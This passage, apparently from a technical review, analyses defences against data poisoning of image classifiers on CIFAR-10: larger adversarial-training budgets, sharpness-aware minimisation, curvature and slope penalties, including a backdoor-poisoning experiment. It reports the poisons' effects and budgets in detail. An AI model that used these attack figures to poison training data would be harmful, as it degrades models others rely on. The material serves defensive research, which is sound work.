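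The argument also holds when the poison and test budgets differ, as long as the training budget is at least their sum. Deferred Poisoning's 3/255 plus a test-time change of 5/255 comes to 8/255, the usual training budget. ADVIN's 32/255 plus a test budget of 8/255 would require 40/255.

The theorem doesn't show that training can make the loss small at the larger budget. If the network can't fit images that may change by up to 2ε, the bound stays high and guarantees very little. The bound also covers only clean versions of the training images, so the network still has to generalise to new ones. Tao and colleagues note that this may take much more data when the budget is large.

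### When a smaller increase is enough

In the Gaussian toy model with one strong feature and many weak ones, a training budget of ε + η is enough against hypocritical poison (Theorem 3), where ε is the poison's budget and η is the mean of each weak feature. With ε = 0.2 and η = 0.1, the poison raises each weak mean to 0.3, and a training budget of 0.3 brings it back to zero. A feature with mean zero adds only noise, so the best classifier ignores it.

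The theorem also states that any smaller budget leaves the classifier relying on all the weak features. The same numbers show that how heavily it relies on them depends on the budget.

| Training budget | Strong mean after the worst change | Weak means after the worst change | Robust accuracy on clean data, test budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.05% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 4% |
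| 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 66% |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 99.2% |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 99.2% |

Raising the budget above 0.3 does no harm in this example because the strong feature is still easy to detect. Real images contain patterns of many strengths, so each increase probably also removes some that were useful and fairly robust.

### Larger budgets against hypocritical poison

Tao and colleagues tried training budgets between 8/255 and 16/255 on fully poisoned CIFAR-10 images, with a poison budget of 8/255. The best training budget was 14/255 for standard adversarial training and MART, and 12/255 for TRADES. They also tried keeping the training budget at 8/255 and adding data augmentation, including Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each image, and AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of transformations.

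| Training on poisoned images | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard, 8/255 | 88.07% | 37.61% | 35.44% |
| with random noise | 87.62% | 38.35% | 36.25% |
| with blurring | 83.95% | 42.80% | 40.07% |
| with Cutout | 88.26% | 39.77% | 37.61% |
| with AutoAugment | 86.24% | 40.19% | 35.07% |
| standard, 14/255 | 80.00% | 52.92% | 48.63% |
| TRADES, 12/255 | 79.63% | 51.77% | 47.83% |
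| MART, 14/255 | 77.29% | 53.82% | 47.67% |

Increasing the budget to 14/255 raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 13 points, nearly three times the gain from blurring, the best augmentation. AutoAugment seemed to help under PGD, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was no better than with no augmentation. MART had the highest accuracy under PGD but was slightly behind the other two large-budget methods under AutoAttack.

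The 48.63% is higher than the 46.99% that the same architecture reached after training on clean images at 8/255. This does not prove that the poison had become harmless, because the larger budget might have helped on clean images too. Tao and colleagues did not train a network on clean data at 14/255, which a fair comparison would need. Other results suggest that the gain would have been small. When Dong and colleagues raised the budget from 8/255 to 12/255 on clean CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy rose by less than a point. The poisoned network was therefore probably within a point or two of what clean data would have given.

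The defended network's clean accuracy was also only about two points below that of an unpoisoned network trained at 8/255 (80.00% against 82.17%). The defense lowered clean accuracy by eight points, from 88.07%, but the poison had inflated that earlier figure.

### Larger budgets against ADVIN

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* does include the clean comparison, with ResNet-18s trained on either clean or fully poisoned CIFAR-10 images at five training budgets. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20-step PGD.

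| Training budget | Trained on clean data | Trained on ADVIN |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.62% / 29.26% | 18.05% / 0% |
| 4/255 | 90.17% / 41.05% | 22.16% / 0% |
| 8/255 | 85.14% / 51.71% | 56.52% / 0.57% |
| 16/255 | 67.94% / 52.54% | 67.36% / 44.25% |
| 32/255 | 34.50% / 29.38% | 32.53% / 27.83% |

With a budget of 16/255, the poisoned network recovered most of its robustness, ending about eight points less robust than the clean one. It was also more accurate on clean images than at 8/255, so the larger budget had no drawback for a developer with this dataset. This budget is only half the size of the poison and well below the 40/255 needed for the guarantee.

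At a budget of 32/255, the poison made little difference only because training on clean data had become nearly as bad. Meeting the theorem's condition would have been useless here. Two other training methods, TRADES and MART, were no substitute for a larger budget, since they left less than 2% robust accuracy at the usual one.

### Defences against Deferred Poisoning

Deferred Poisoning makes ordinarily trained networks more fragile, so the developer may not have planned to use adversarial training. He et al. tested several defences on CIFAR-10 with a poison budget of 3/255. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then the smallest change that fools the model with FGSM and with DeepFool. Higher is better for all three figures.

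| Training | VGG16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean data, no defence | 89% / 1.86% / 1.19% | 81% / 1.62% / 1.24% | 78% / 2.84% / 1.21% |
| poisoned, no defence | 75% / 0.58% / 0.32% | 76% / 0.79% / 0.39% | 73% / 1.38% / 0.45% |
| ImageNet pretraining | 78% / 0.85% / 0.35% | 75% / 1.12% / 0.42% | 72% / 0.66% / 0.34% |
| JPEG compression | 78% / 0.85% / 0.45% | 79% / 1.16% / 0.60% | 78% / 0.98% / 0.49% |
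| sharpness-aware minimisation | 76% / 0.57% / 0.30% | 79% / 0.84% / 0.41% | 78% / 0.98% / 0.39% |
| adversarial training | 78% / 0.71% / 0.94% | 79% / 1.07% / 0.79% | 78% / 1.51% / 0.87% |
| reduced input curvature | 80% / 1.72% / 1.52% | 71% / 1.93% / 1.54% | 68% / 2.51% / 1.83% |

JPEG compression recovered some or all of the lost clean accuracy but little of the robustness. On the ResNet-50, it restored accuracy to 78% while the smallest FGSM change fell further, from 1.38% to 0.98%. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would think the compression had worked. Cutout made almost no difference to VGG16.

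He and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is not entirely effective, citing the small FGSM gain on VGG16, but under DeepFool it recovered about 70% of the lost robustness on the same network. Their adversarial training also appears to have been weak. If a network withstands 8/255 on half its test images, the smallest successful change must average at least 1.5%, but PGD needed an average of only 0.77% on their VGG16. The budget argument is a reason to expect more protection from adversarial training at the usual 8/255, which would cover this poison plus test-time changes of up to 5/255.

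Their own defence adds a penalty to the training loss that directly reduces the loss's curvature with respect to the input, which the poison is designed to increase. On VGG16, it raised the smallest FGSM change from 0.58% to 1.72%, close to the clean network's 1.86%, and also raised clean accuracy. On both ResNets, it lowered clean accuracy by five points. As with the larger budgets, they do not report a comparison with a network trained on clean data with the same penalty. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already shown that penalising curvature makes *unpoisoned* networks more robust, so some of the improvement probably comes from this general benefit rather than from reversing the poison.

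### Why flatness in the weights does not give flatness in the inputs

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|v\|\le\rho} L(f_{w+v}(x),y)$$

It resembles adversarial training, but the worst-case change *v* is to the weights instead of the image. He et al. suggest that it fails because their poison raises the loss's curvature with respect to the image, which is different from its curvature with respect to the weights.

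A linear classifier with two classes makes the difference clear. Let the true class's lead be *s* = *w*·*x*, and let *p* be the probability the classifier gives that class. The two Hessians are

$$H_{\text{input}}=p(1-p)\,ww^{\top}\qquad\text{and}\qquad H_{\text{weights}}=p(1-p)\,xx^{\top}$$

Suppose an image has pixel values (1, 0). Weights of (2, 0) and (2, 6) both give a lead of 2, so the classifier is equally confident with either. The largest curvature with respect to the weights is about 0.1 for both. But going from (2, 0) to (2, 6) raises the largest curvature with respect to the image tenfold, from 0.4 to 4.2, and shrinks the distance to a wrong label from 1 to 0.32. SAM does not favor the safer weights, (2, 0), based on this image alone. Other training images might lead it to favor them, if their second pixel is not zero.

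Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) improves robustness somewhat when the training data is clean. In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) found that it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 3.4% to 25.4% and clean accuracy from 76.0% to 78.7%. The attack could make only small changes, with an L2 norm of at most 32/255. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that is about half a brightness step per value. Adversarial training reached 52% to 58% robust accuracy in the same test, with clean accuracy between 58% and 64%.

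Their explanation starts from a single layer that multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*. Changing the input by δ adds *W*δ to the output, and changing the weights by *V* adds *Vx*, so a network whose later layers tolerate one disturbance may also tolerate the other. The effect is weak in their toy model, where a weight change of 0.1 during SAM training raises the relative weight on the robust feature by less than 1%. Adversarial training doubles that relative weight when its perturbation budget is half the mean of a non-robust feature.

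*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) links flatness in the weights to robustness among adversarially trained networks. This setting differs from He and colleagues' test of SAM because the loss in adversarial training already includes the worst change to the image.

Flatness is also awkward to rely on. In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) adds the same vector to the last-layer weights of every class. All the class scores rise equally, so the predictions stay the same, but a common estimate of flatness can become arbitrarily bad. In tests on CIFAR-10 networks, such a shift multiplied the estimate by 100 without meaningfully affecting how the loss responded to changes.

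Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* that flatness gives robustness only close to an image. Further away, they often found adversarial examples in large flat regions where the network was confidently wrong.

Even their local guarantee has a gap, which Opazo demonstrates with three training examples at the same point, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of two thirds. The slopes of the loss cancel across the three examples, but no individual slope is zero. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a label-1 example by over 210 times the limit given by the published formula, because the formula leaves out the slope.

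The slope also mattered in trained networks. Opazo changed the last internal representation of CIFAR-10 test images by 0.1% of its length in the worst direction, and the slope's contribution to the loss was typically about ten times the curvature estimate. This suggests that a defence that reduces only curvature could miss much of the harm from very small changes, although the test did not change the images' pixels.

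### Penalising the slope

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* studies a defence that penalises the slope of the loss with respect to the input:

$$J(w)=\mathbb{E}[L]+\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x L\|^2$$

A larger κ makes the penalty stronger. Training with this penalty is close to adversarial training with a small budget, because a change of length ε can raise the loss by about ε times the length of the slope.

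The paper concerns mislabelled and backdoor poisons, not clean-label poisons that lower robustness in general. Its theory uses kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples and that can stand in for very wide networks. Let *K* be the matrix of similarities between training examples, λ the usual penalty on complexity and *G* a matrix built from the slopes of the similarity function. The model's effective number of degrees of freedom, a measure of how closely it can fit the data, is

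$$\text{df}(\kappa)=\text{tr}\big[K(K+\lambda I+\kappa G)^{-1}\big]$$

This number falls as κ grows, because κ*G* enlarges the matrix that the formula inverts. The penalty limits the poison's influence by making the model less able to fit detail of any kind.

For similarity functions that depend only on the difference between two inputs, the paper separates the fit into patterns of different fineness. A pattern with frequency ω and strength *k*(ω) in the similarity function keeps a share of

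$$s(\omega)=\frac{k(\omega)}{k(\omega)+\lambda+\kappa\|\omega\|^2}$$

Suppose two patterns both have strength 1, and λ and κ are both 0.1. A coarse pattern with ‖ω‖² = 1 keeps 83% of its size, while a fine one with ‖ω‖² = 100 keeps 9%. Without the penalty, each would keep 91%. The formula shrinks the fine pattern by the same amount whether it is a planted trigger or real detail.

The theorem proves this trade-off only for this penalty, not for every defence, although the paper calls it unavoidable. The paper's account of near-identical poisons also appears to contain an error. Such poisons are hard to detect when their distance from the triggered image is small compared with the length scale of the similarity function. A larger length scale makes this condition easier to meet, but the paper states that the penalty makes it harder to meet by increasing the length scale.

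Experiments with a 110-layer ResNet show a similar trade-off. They used standard augmentation and poisoned 2% of the training set. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then the backdoor's success rate.

| Penalty κ | 90 passes through the data | 450 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85% / 82.10% | 84.19% / 88.18% |
| 30,000 | 79.18% / 71.96% | 82.28% / 81.99% |
| 100,000 | 75.17% / 6.63% | 79.05% / 70.68% |

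After 90 passes, the strongest penalty nearly stopped the backdoor, but accuracy was 5.7 points lower than with the weakest penalty. Longer training raised accuracy by 3.9 points, but the backdoor then succeeded 71% of the time. The paper recommends longer training to get both accuracy and protection, but this table only weakly supports that. The network with 79.05% accuracy after 450 passes was hardly safer than the one with 79.18% after 90.

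No one appears to have tested the slope penalty on hypocritical perturbations. If the penalty behaves like a training budget, one tuned on clean data would probably be too weak, just as a budget of 8/255 is too weak.

### Accuracy, computation and an unknown attacker

A developer usually doesn't know whether the data are poisoned, so the accuracy lost on clean data matters too. In the ADVIN experiments on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy from 85.14% to 67.94% and raised robust accuracy by less than a point. Dong and colleagues' smaller increase, to 12/255, lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. Tao and colleagues suggest combining larger budgets with methods that reduce the loss of accuracy, but leave this to future work.

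Finding the right budget also takes a lot of computation. Trying 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16/255 requires five rounds of adversarial training, which by Pan's estimate take roughly fifty times the computation of a single ordinary run.

The defender also doesn't know the attacker's budget. At a test budget of 8/255, training at 14/255 is guaranteed to protect only against poison of up to 6/255. It also worked well against hypocritical poison of 8/255, but ADVIN required a larger training budget. No practical training budget covers visible stickers, because their pixels can take any value.

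The developer can't make this choice using held-out images from the same poisoned collection, because a fragile network can look as good on them as a robust one. The developer needs trusted images from elsewhere. A thousand would be enough to detect a 13-point gain like the one from 8/255 to 14/255, but not to reliably distinguish 12/255 from 14/255, because the sampling error on a robust accuracy near 50% would be about 1.6 points.
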